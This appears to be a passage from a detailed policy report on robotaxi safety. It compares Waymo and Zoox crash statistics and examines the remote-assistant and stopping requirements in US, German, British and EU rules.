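Abrupt braking could still be a problem in some places. ScienceBlog, summarising a paper on Waymo's crashes up to January 2025, reported that in Phoenix other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind slightly more often than the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues didn't publish rear-end rates by city, so their study doesn't show whether Phoenix is different.

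*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which doesn't require mileage figures. It roughly estimates how much a type of vehicle is on the road from how often others hit it. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle 0.121 times for every time they were hit. For human drivers the ratio is exactly 1. The two-to-13 count in the IIHS study gives a similar ratio of about 0.15.

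The paper acknowledges that this method is unreliable if driverless vehicles attract rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Being hit would then no longer measure exposure alone, and the method would overstate the difference from human drivers. As a check, the paper compared how often vehicles were stationary when hit from behind. Driverless vehicles were stationary less often, in 52% of cases compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles.

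That check offers limited reassurance, because abrupt braking could produce more collisions with moving robotaxis, which would fit the lower share of stationary ones. In the calculation above, the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits the robotaxi while it is still rolling at about 5 mph. A better test would be to examine each vehicle's speed in the last few seconds before impact.

The same paper found a much clearer difference in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. The driverless vehicle was stationary in 65% of them, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Some of these collisions probably happened because drivers misjudged the space while passing a robotaxi stopped in or beside the lane. If so, they are a drawback of stopping whenever the software is uncertain, though the figures don't separate those stops from ordinary ones at a light or kerb.

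NHTSA staff have also sorted the crash reports by type. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes. It doesn't separate serious crashes from trivial ones, but Teoh and colleagues found its pattern of crash types consistent with their own.

### Waymo's figures and the independent ones

Waymo publishes newer and larger figures than the IIHS. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over that distance.

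Rear-end collisions between vehicles show the smallest improvement of the injury crash types Waymo lists. It counted 88, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, a drop of 48%. At intersections, it counted 15 collisions, compared with an expected 404. Rear-end collisions make up about one in six injury crashes in the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's. The company doesn't report how often its car was the one that was hit, but the IIHS results suggest this was so in most of these crashes, which even a perfect ADS can't always prevent.

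The two analyses agree closely on injuries. The IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, although the underlying rates differ.

| | IIHS study | Waymo's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
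| Adjustment for injury crashes that human drivers don't report | None | Assumes that 32% go unreported |
| Human drivers compared | Whole urban areas, without freeways | Adjusted towards the streets where Waymo drives, without freeways |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is higher than the IIHS's, partly because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets. Its rate for its own cars is also higher, because it counts crashes with minor alleged injuries that the IIHS researchers thought nobody would have reported. The two methods give nearly the same percentage, which is somewhat reassuring. But the IIHS used Waymo's mileage figures, the only ones available, so an error in them would affect both results.

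The IIHS comparison also varies a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Human drivers in the wider San Francisco area, which includes Oakland, may have had easier roads than Waymo's cars in the city itself. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo's figure was based on two crashes.

Critics of Waymo's figures object to the comparison with average human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that such a driver may be distracted or in an old car, so the comparison may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This is a fair objection to claims about the skill of Waymo's software, but it matters less to pedestrians, who benefit from the braking whichever part of the car is responsible.

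Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, has argued that safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. The injury statistics do leave out both. An ambulance waiting behind a stopped robotaxi doesn't appear in either analysis unless the two collide.

Empty cars also improve the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody in it. If a driver runs into the back of an empty robotaxi, only the people in the driver's car can get hurt. This is a benefit, but empty robotaxis also add to the traffic.

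Crash counts without mileage are of little use for comparisons. Infobae also gives a total of 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, but that total doesn't show how severe they were. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

### The missing record of vehicles without a wheel

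None of these rates covers vehicles without a steering wheel. The IIHS study included 53 Zoox crashes and judged that ten might have been worth reporting to the police, but it classed none of the 53 as driverless operation. These crashes therefore provide very little information about a Zoox that carries the public with no employee on board.

No one could calculate a crash rate from newer Zoox reports either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reports that when Zoox received federal approval to charge fares, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that "there really was no data behind the promises". Zoox said at the time that more than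 half a million people had ridden in its vehicles, but the length of those rides is unknown.

Even with full reporting, a company with a small fleet would need years to show that its vehicles have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. A company with no such crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. If each of Zoox's 105 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, that would take nearly four years. At the same daily mileage, the 2,500 vehicles that Zoox may deploy under its approval would take about two months.

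Minor injuries would provide evidence sooner, but only if companies record them consistently. *Report 30610-15722* lists the Austin crash as property damage with no reported injuries, even though the passenger felt dazed and asked for emergency services. The form may reflect what Zoox knew by its five-day deadline.

The missing steering wheel probably has little effect on how often other drivers hit these vehicles. A Zoox and a driverless Jaguar both rely on the ADS to brake, and the driver behind has the same gap. The Zoox's unusual shape might make other drivers keep their distance, or stare at it instead of the road. The missing wheel is more likely to matter after a crash, because a police officer can't drive a damaged Zoox to the kerb.

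### Sending a warning to the car behind

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication could give cars information about things their drivers can't see. Each equipped car broadcasts a short radio message, typically ten times a second, with its position, speed, direction and brake status. A newer type of message also describes objects that the sender's sensors have detected. A robotaxi could use it to send a connected van the position of a pedestrian hidden from the van by a bus.

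In a trial in Ann Arbor, the University of Michigan equipped nearly 3,000 vehicles with the technology from 2012 onwards and showed that different makes could exchange messages and warn their drivers. But to achieve the 0.2-second response in the table, the receiving car would have to brake by itself, because a driver needs time to react to a warning. For the car directly behind, a warning may arrive barely sooner than the brake lights. It helps more when a bend or a lorry hides them.

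The basic message also reports braking only after it has begun, so it wouldn't include a remote employee's order to stop. A company that wanted to give advance notice would need another message and cars that could interpret it.

Most of the claimed safety benefits are projections. In 2014 NHTSA estimated that left-turn and intersection warnings could prevent between 25,000 and 592,000 American crashes and save between 49 and 1,083 lives a year. The agency was very uncertain, as these wide ranges show, and it assumed that every vehicle had the technology. NHTSA later proposed requiring the technology in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In the meantime, the federal communications regulator had reassigned more than half of the radio band meant for it.

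Very few cars on American roads have the equipment. General Motors fitted it to the Cadillac CTS from the 2017 model year but has since stopped making that model. Europe has more, mainly because Volkswagen began fitting it to the Golf around 2020, but perhaps only one car in 100 there can use it.

At that share, two cars that meet at random have a one in 10,000 chance of both being connected. A robotaxi company can improve the odds by equipping its own fleet, but the car behind would still receive the message in only one of 100 stops. Even if that car braked within 0.2 seconds, an unconnected driver behind it would still have to react without the message.

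Automatic emergency braking will probably do more for robotaxis in the next few years. Many newer cars can detect with radar or a camera that the vehicle ahead is slowing, and brake if the driver doesn't. The system needs no equipment on the robotaxi and also works behind an ordinary car. An unconnected car may therefore react quickly, as long as its own sensors can detect the danger.

### One control room and a closed track

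Remote intervention is much easier on driverless metros, where trains don't share the track with other traffic. Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since 2002. On a modern automatic line, the signalling system tracks the trains and lets each one travel only as far as the track ahead is clear. If a train loses contact, it stops. Staff in one control room can halt every train on the line, and the signalling keeps the following trains far enough back to stop safely.

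Metro trains manage this even though they brake much less sharply than cars. At a typical emergency braking rate of about 1.2 metres per second squared, a train at 50 mph needs around 210 metres to stop, five times as far as the robotaxi in the calculation. The long distance is acceptable because the system allows for it before the train behind sets off. On a road, the driver behind chooses the gap, which may be one second.

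A robotaxi company could send a stop command to its whole fleet, but it couldn't stop the other vehicles on the road. When Baidu's cars were stranded in Wuhan, traffic kept moving past them. Metro tracks are closed to road traffic, so a passenger in a halted train may be stuck in a tunnel for a while but isn't at risk from a lorry coming up behind. This is also why many metros can let a train continue to the next station after a passenger pulls the emergency handle. When a robotaxi passenger asks to pull over, the car has to find a gap in traffic and an empty stretch of kerb.

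Even a closed track becomes more dangerous when a manually driven vehicle enters it. In May 2021 an empty, manually driven train went the wrong way on an automatic line in Kuala Lumpur and hit a driverless train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people.

A city could reproduce some of a metro's advantages by giving robotaxis their own lane. A stop command would be safer there because the vehicles behind could all belong to the same system. But pedestrians would still have to cross the lane, ambulances might need to use it, and passengers would still want to get out on ordinary streets.

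## What regulators require

In a letter of 4 August 2025, before it let Zoox carry the public, NHTSA allowed the company's vehicles to run only while a trained remote assistant was, at all times, "attentive and prepared to initiate each Vehicle to stop, remain stopped, or pull over".

### An attentive assistant

"Attentive" could mean that the assistant watches every vehicle, or only that they are awake at a desk and ready for a request. Zoox seems to have described the job both ways. According to the letter, it had told NHTSA that its remote assistants would "monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". In its reply to Markey a few months later, Zoox wrote that they are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system (ADS) asks for help.

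Zoox can probably satisfy the condition either way, but if a vehicle misread a lane closure, its automated driving system would not request help, so only a remote assistant who was watching could catch the error.

Zoox would have needed only 27 people on duty to watch all 105 of its vehicles constantly, if one person could follow four vehicles, as in the earlier estimate for Waymo. The published conditions don't set a maximum number of vehicles per assistant.

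They also set no time limit for a stop. NHTSA withheld some limits on remote operations because Zoox claimed confidentiality, so the full letter may contain one. The letter allowed Zoox to drive at up to 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. At that speed, under the earlier assumptions, a vehicle stops within 94 metres if the assistant is already watching it and within 235 metres if the assistant takes ten seconds to respond. Zoox could argue that the assistant was "prepared" in both cases.

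An assistant also needs a working connection. Zoox had to tell NHTSA about any loss of contact with its operations centre that lasted more than 15 seconds. A vehicle going 45 mph could therefore travel about 300 metres without contact, and Zoox would not have to report it. During that time, the ADS would have to make any stop by itself.

The letter limited remote driving to recovery, repositioning and other short jobs (Zoox's "Rovebot operation"), so an assistant could not steer a vehicle out of danger during a normal trip. The assistant may have been able to sound the horn, because NHTSA required that either the ADS or the assistant be able to do so at all times, loudly enough to be heard from 200 feet away. A horn may do more good than a stop command if, for example, a lorry starts backing towards a stationary Zoox.

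### Two minutes in a lane

Zoox had to notify NHTSA within five business days if a vehicle was stopped in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help, or if someone had to come and recover a vehicle from a lane. It had one business day to report a crash or an injury.

The two-minute rule is a threshold for reporting, and the letter sets no deadline for Zoox to move the vehicle. Field staff had to be available to go to any vehicle, but they could take half an hour to arrive without breaking a published condition.

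Even so, NHTSA gets information about Zoox that it doesn't routinely get about Waymo. Some of the Waymo cars that waited for a remote agent's answer during the San Francisco power cut would probably have met the threshold at which Zoox must file a notice. Waymo didn't have to file any, because its cars still have steering wheels and pedals and need no exemption.

NHTSA also required monthly reports from Zoox on several kinds of event:

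- any unplanned confirmation, assistance or guidance from a remote assistant
- attempts to reach a minimal risk condition
- system failures and unplanned disengagements of the ADS
- acceleration or braking above 0.5 g, or above 95% of the maximum deceleration if that is lower.

The stopping distances in this report assume braking of about 0.6 g, so every stop that hard would appear in the reports. Zoox also had to give each vehicle's monthly mileage, so NHTSA should be able to calculate how often Zoox's staff help per mile, a figure all seven companies refused to give Markey. The letter doesn't require Zoox to publish that figure.

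One condition barred Zoox from operating in heavy smoke, fog or rain, in snow, or in winds above 25 mph. Such a limit works only if the ADS or a person notices the weather. In June 2026, a Zoox vehicle drove into a smoky fire scene. This may not have been a violation, because the letter allowed brief deviations when a vehicle encountered something unexpected. Zoox reported the event five days later under its exemption's reporting requirements, according to NHTSA's copy of the recall report.

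### The commercial exemption

The 2025 permission covered free demonstration rides and expired on 4 August 2026. In July, NHTSA had already granted Zoox a replacement, which exempted its vehicle for two years from parts of eight safety standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. Zoox could now charge fares once it had the necessary state permits.

The fleet limit is almost certainly 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. Carrier Management quoted NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as allowing that number, and Zoox had asked for up to 2,500 in each 12-month period, according to the application notice in Federal Register (2026). Funk and O'Neil, however, reported a limit of 2,500 over the full two years.

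Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must publish maps of where they operate, report crashes and inappropriate stops, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

It is unclear whether Zoox must still have an attentive assistant ready to stop each vehicle. The summary of NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* mentions terms and conditions but no such assistant, and the press accounts don't mention one either. This is weak evidence that NHTSA dropped the requirement, since a summary leaves out most conditions.

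The requirements could also change during the two years, because NHTSA now sets some operating terms in Operational Authorizations, which it can revise as the technology develops. A manufacturer can begin under an initial authorization and request changes later, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a guide to the process by the law firm Baker Donelson. NHTSA could therefore require constant monitoring of a new fleet and relax that requirement after a year of good results, or add it after a bad year. In March it said it would publish any letters changing such terms, so outsiders should be able to follow the changes.

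The rule on location addresses one of Markey's complaints, but it applies only to Zoox, so Waymo can still use its centres in the Philippines. When a vehicle has to be stopped, where the operator is matters much less than whether they are watching it.

NHTSA's decision also had a narrow legal basis. In a passage quoted by Axios, the agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. It could ask whether a Zoox brakes as well as a car with a pedal, but that comparison did not cover whether the ADS brakes at the right moment.

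The law still lets NHTSA attach whatever terms it considers appropriate, such as requiring a standby assistant. Even if the agency found the brakes equivalent and admitted that it has no standard for the software, it could require a person who can order a stop.

### The brake pedal and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own car models meet the federal standards and can sell them without prior approval from regulators. NHTSA can inspect the models afterwards. One of the standards requires a brake pedal. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting robotaxis do without one, and the proposal was still pending when Zoox got its exemption at the end of July.

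If the change takes effect, manufacturers will have one less reason to ask for an exemption. NHTSA is also proposing to revise other rules written for human drivers, such as the one on rear-view mirrors. A company that can meet all the revised standards will not need an exemption, so the agency will not be able to use exemption terms to require a standby assistant, two-minute reports or a limit on the fleet. It would need to put such requirements into a general rule.

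Tesla is already operating without an exemption. Axios reported in July that Tesla had not sought approval for the Cybercab and was unlikely to, since it has long bet that it needs no permission. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Aurora, thought that NHTSA's statement about its limited authority would make it easier for Tesla to self-certify the car. *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* says Tesla would need an approval similar to Zoox's.

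Levin has the stronger argument as long as the pedal requirement stands. Grant may be right that NHTSA can't object to Tesla's software on these grounds, but the missing pedal is a hardware issue. Tesla would have to show that the Cybercab meets the braking standard another way, and Zoox's history suggests this is difficult.

Zoox first certified that its vehicle met federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023, inspected two vehicles and sent Zoox a report in December 2024. In the document that closed the case, NHTSA described "multiple apparent noncompliances" with those standards. Zoox then asked for a demonstration exemption, and NHTSA required the company to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied.

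That investigation took more than two years and involved a small fleet. The Cybercab's launch in September led to a separate federal safety probe. If that probe also lasts two years, Tesla could have many thousands of the cars on the road before it ends.

Tesla has made no promises to NHTSA as part of an exemption for the Cybercab. Federal crash-reporting duties and recall powers still apply, and Texas requires a driverless vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its ADS fails. But no published federal condition requires Tesla to have someone ready to stop the car when the ADS detects no problem.

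Morrison expects the first general federal standards for automated driving systems by the end of the Trump administration, due in January 2029. NHTSA is paying for a $5 million industry project to develop the technical basis for them. The project lasts three years from July 2026, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), so the agency would have to write the standards before the project ends to meet that date. In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The new version will cover remote assistance and what a vehicle should do after a crash.

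### California and the states

Zoox also needs permission from some states. It planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, but to do so in California it needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. California also expects a driverless vehicle to meet the federal standards or have an exemption from them, so Tesla could find it harder to bring the Cybercab there than to Texas.

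California's 2018 rules required a company testing without a driver to monitor each vehicle's status continuously and keep a communication link to it. A remote operator had to be able to talk to the passengers, but the ability to drive the vehicle or bring it to a minimal risk condition was optional. A company could monitor a car's status by checking its location and battery, without watching the road or knowing that the car was in a closed lane.

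California's newer rules include deadlines, mostly for dealing with emergency services. Under the DMV's 2026 revision, companies have 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency officials. A separate state law gives them two minutes to direct their fleets out of or away from an area that officials have marked as an emergency. The law took effect in July 2026, months after Waymo's incident manager declined to promise San Francisco that the city's "avoid the area" messages would go straight into the company's software.

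The 30-second limit on answering calls would have helped greatly during the power cut, when one dispatcher stayed on the line with Waymo for 53 minutes. But a prompt answer helps only if the employee who picks up can move the car. The two-minute limit is short enough for a building fire but far too long for a collision. A car that is already stuck, like the Waymos at the July fireworks, may be unable to meet it.

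Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, has proposed a bill that would impose similar duties nationwide. It would require companies to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and to comply within two minutes with orders to avoid an area, which could last up to 72 hours, according to Fischer. NHTSA could fine companies that failed to comply. The agency would also have two years to write minimum standards for how driverless vehicles must support first responders. Those standards would give legal force to the demands in Morrison's July letter.

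Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary national programme that could override state rules, and for higher limits on exempted vehicles. The companies reasonably complain that they face 50 sets of rules. But if Congress overrode California's deadlines before a federal rule replaced them, firefighters waiting on hold would be worse off.

### Germany, Britain and the European Union

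Germany comes closest to a general legal requirement for a remote stop command. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving provides for a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function while the vehicle is in operation and can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition when the function is switched off, so the supervisor needs no steering wheel.

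The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch continuously. The vehicle must be able to drive without permanent supervision and must signal when the supervisor should consider switching it off. The supervisor must then act *unverzüglich*, a German legal term meaning without culpable delay. A court might accept a delay of five seconds in one case and a minute in another.

A German supervisor therefore has the power to stop a vehicle in a closed lane but may never learn that it is there. The supervisor's duty to switch the vehicle off depends mainly on a signal from the same system that misread the road. A passenger's call could provide the missing warning, as it could in the United States.

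The law is more cautious about bad advice. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and go to a minimal risk condition. American companies described a similar safeguard to Markey. Both safeguards depend on the vehicle recognising the danger, so a vehicle in Munich might also fail to notice a wrong answer about a school bus's signals.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". To be authorised as self-driving, it must be able to travel this way safely and legally. A manufacturer therefore can't meet this requirement by relying on an employee to step in when the software fails.

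NHTSA's attentive assistant seems to be the kind of person Parliament had in mind, at least if "attentive" means watching. A British company could perhaps add such an assistant as an extra precaution, but the vehicle would have to be safe enough without one. This approach is sensible because people perform badly when they monitor automation for hours, but it gives companies little incentive to pay for someone who might catch a rare mistake.

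A British vehicle with nobody in charge on board must have a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act doesn't set a deadline for responding, but it leaves the detail to regulations, which could include one. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer may include a remote operator in its safety concept but doesn't have to, and the ADS must do the driving either way. Passengers must be able to request a stop, which the ADS then carries out, much as it does when someone presses the button in a Cybercab. The regulation originally covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

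UN Regulation No. 157, the source of the 0.35-second braking delay used earlier, gives a human a set time to take over, but it assumes that person is in the driver's seat. It covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways while the driver does something else. After asking the driver to take over, such a car generally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. If a collision is imminent, it must brake without waiting for the driver.

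| Rules | Must a remote person be able to stop a moving vehicle? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's 2025 letter to Zoox | Yes, and must be attentive at all times | None published |
| NHTSA's 2026 exemption for Zoox | Unclear | None published |
| California | Optional under the 2018 testing rules | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials; two minutes to direct cars away from an area |
| Germany | Yes, but need not watch continuously | "Without culpable delay" after the vehicle's signal |
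| United Kingdom | The Act leaves this to regulations | None in the Act |
| European Union | No; a remote operator is optional | None for a remote person |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No; a driver is in the seat | Usually ten seconds for the driver to take over |

None of the rules in the table gives a maximum time, in seconds, for a remote person to stop a moving vehicle. No realistic limit would prevent an imminent collision, which may be why regulators haven't published one. But that doesn't justify having no limit for a continuing hazard. A car driving in a closed freeway lane at 60 mph, for example, could travel over a mile and a half less if it were stopped in 20 seconds instead of two minutes.

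### Whether to keep the wheel and pedals

Morrison argues for dropping manual controls on the grounds that nobody writing standards from the 1970s to the 1990s could foresee a car that drives itself. He told Funk and O'Neil that such a vehicle doesn't really need a steering wheel, wipers or side mirrors, and that software never drives drunk or distracted. It is indeed strange to require a rear-view mirror in a car without a driver.

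The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, went further in its comment on Zoox's application, arguing that Level 4 vehicles get their safety from backup sensors, computers and automatic stopping, so applying rules written for human drivers "does nothing to enhance safety". It wants regulators to judge results instead of equipment, and to use exemptions to collect data from real streets.

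R Street is mostly right while the car is moving, since nobody sits behind the wheel of a Waymo on an ordinary trip. But its argument fails when the car has stopped in front of an ambulance. A police officer can drive a Waymo Jaguar out of the way once the company authorises it, so the steering wheel improves safety in that situation, even though the benefit rarely appears in crash statistics.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* that refusing the exemption could lead to interference with the ADS. A drunk passenger might grab the wheel, for example. But a company can lock most of the controls while the ADS is driving, as Waymo does with the gear selector and parking brake, so the risk of interference is a better argument for locking the controls than for removing them.

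Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects mainly to the lack of evidence. Its president, Cathy Chase, told Axios there seemed to be "a finger on the scale toward the mass deployment of autonomous vehicles". NHTSA replies that the Zoox matches or exceeds a compliant car on the standards the agency waived. The agency says it will adjust the conditions as it sees how the vehicles behave.

That reply is convincing about brakes but much less so about the software, since NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for an ADS. R Street would answer that regulators can't get the data until companies put some vehicles on the road. This is a good argument for allowing 105 vehicles, or for the 2025 letter's initial limit of 50, which NHTSA would lift only after a month of reports and a meeting. It is a weaker argument for allowing 5,000, because it isn't clear why regulators would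 need that many to learn from.

Markey's criticism is about the remote workers who are supposed to help when there is no driver. His staff found no federal standard for their location, licences, response times or connection latency. The companies reply that these workers only advise and that the vehicle stays safe without them, which is probably true for most trips. But NHTSA assumed in its 2025 condition that someone might need to order a stop, and a regulator that depends on such a person should be able to say how quickly that person must act.

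The problem is mainly stopped vehicles, and keeping a steering wheel in every robotaxi would be a clumsy way to solve it. The 2025 letter addressed it more directly by requiring that each Zoox be able to move out of the path of traffic, in automated or manual mode, and that a crew be available to move it. This is the sort of rule R Street says it wants, because it specifies a result and leaves the equipment to the company. NHTSA could add a deadline, such as ten minutes to clear a traffic lane and less in front of a fire station. A company could then meet it with a steering wheel, a remote driver or a controller that police are allowed to use, and would have to pay for enough staff to meet it during a power cut.
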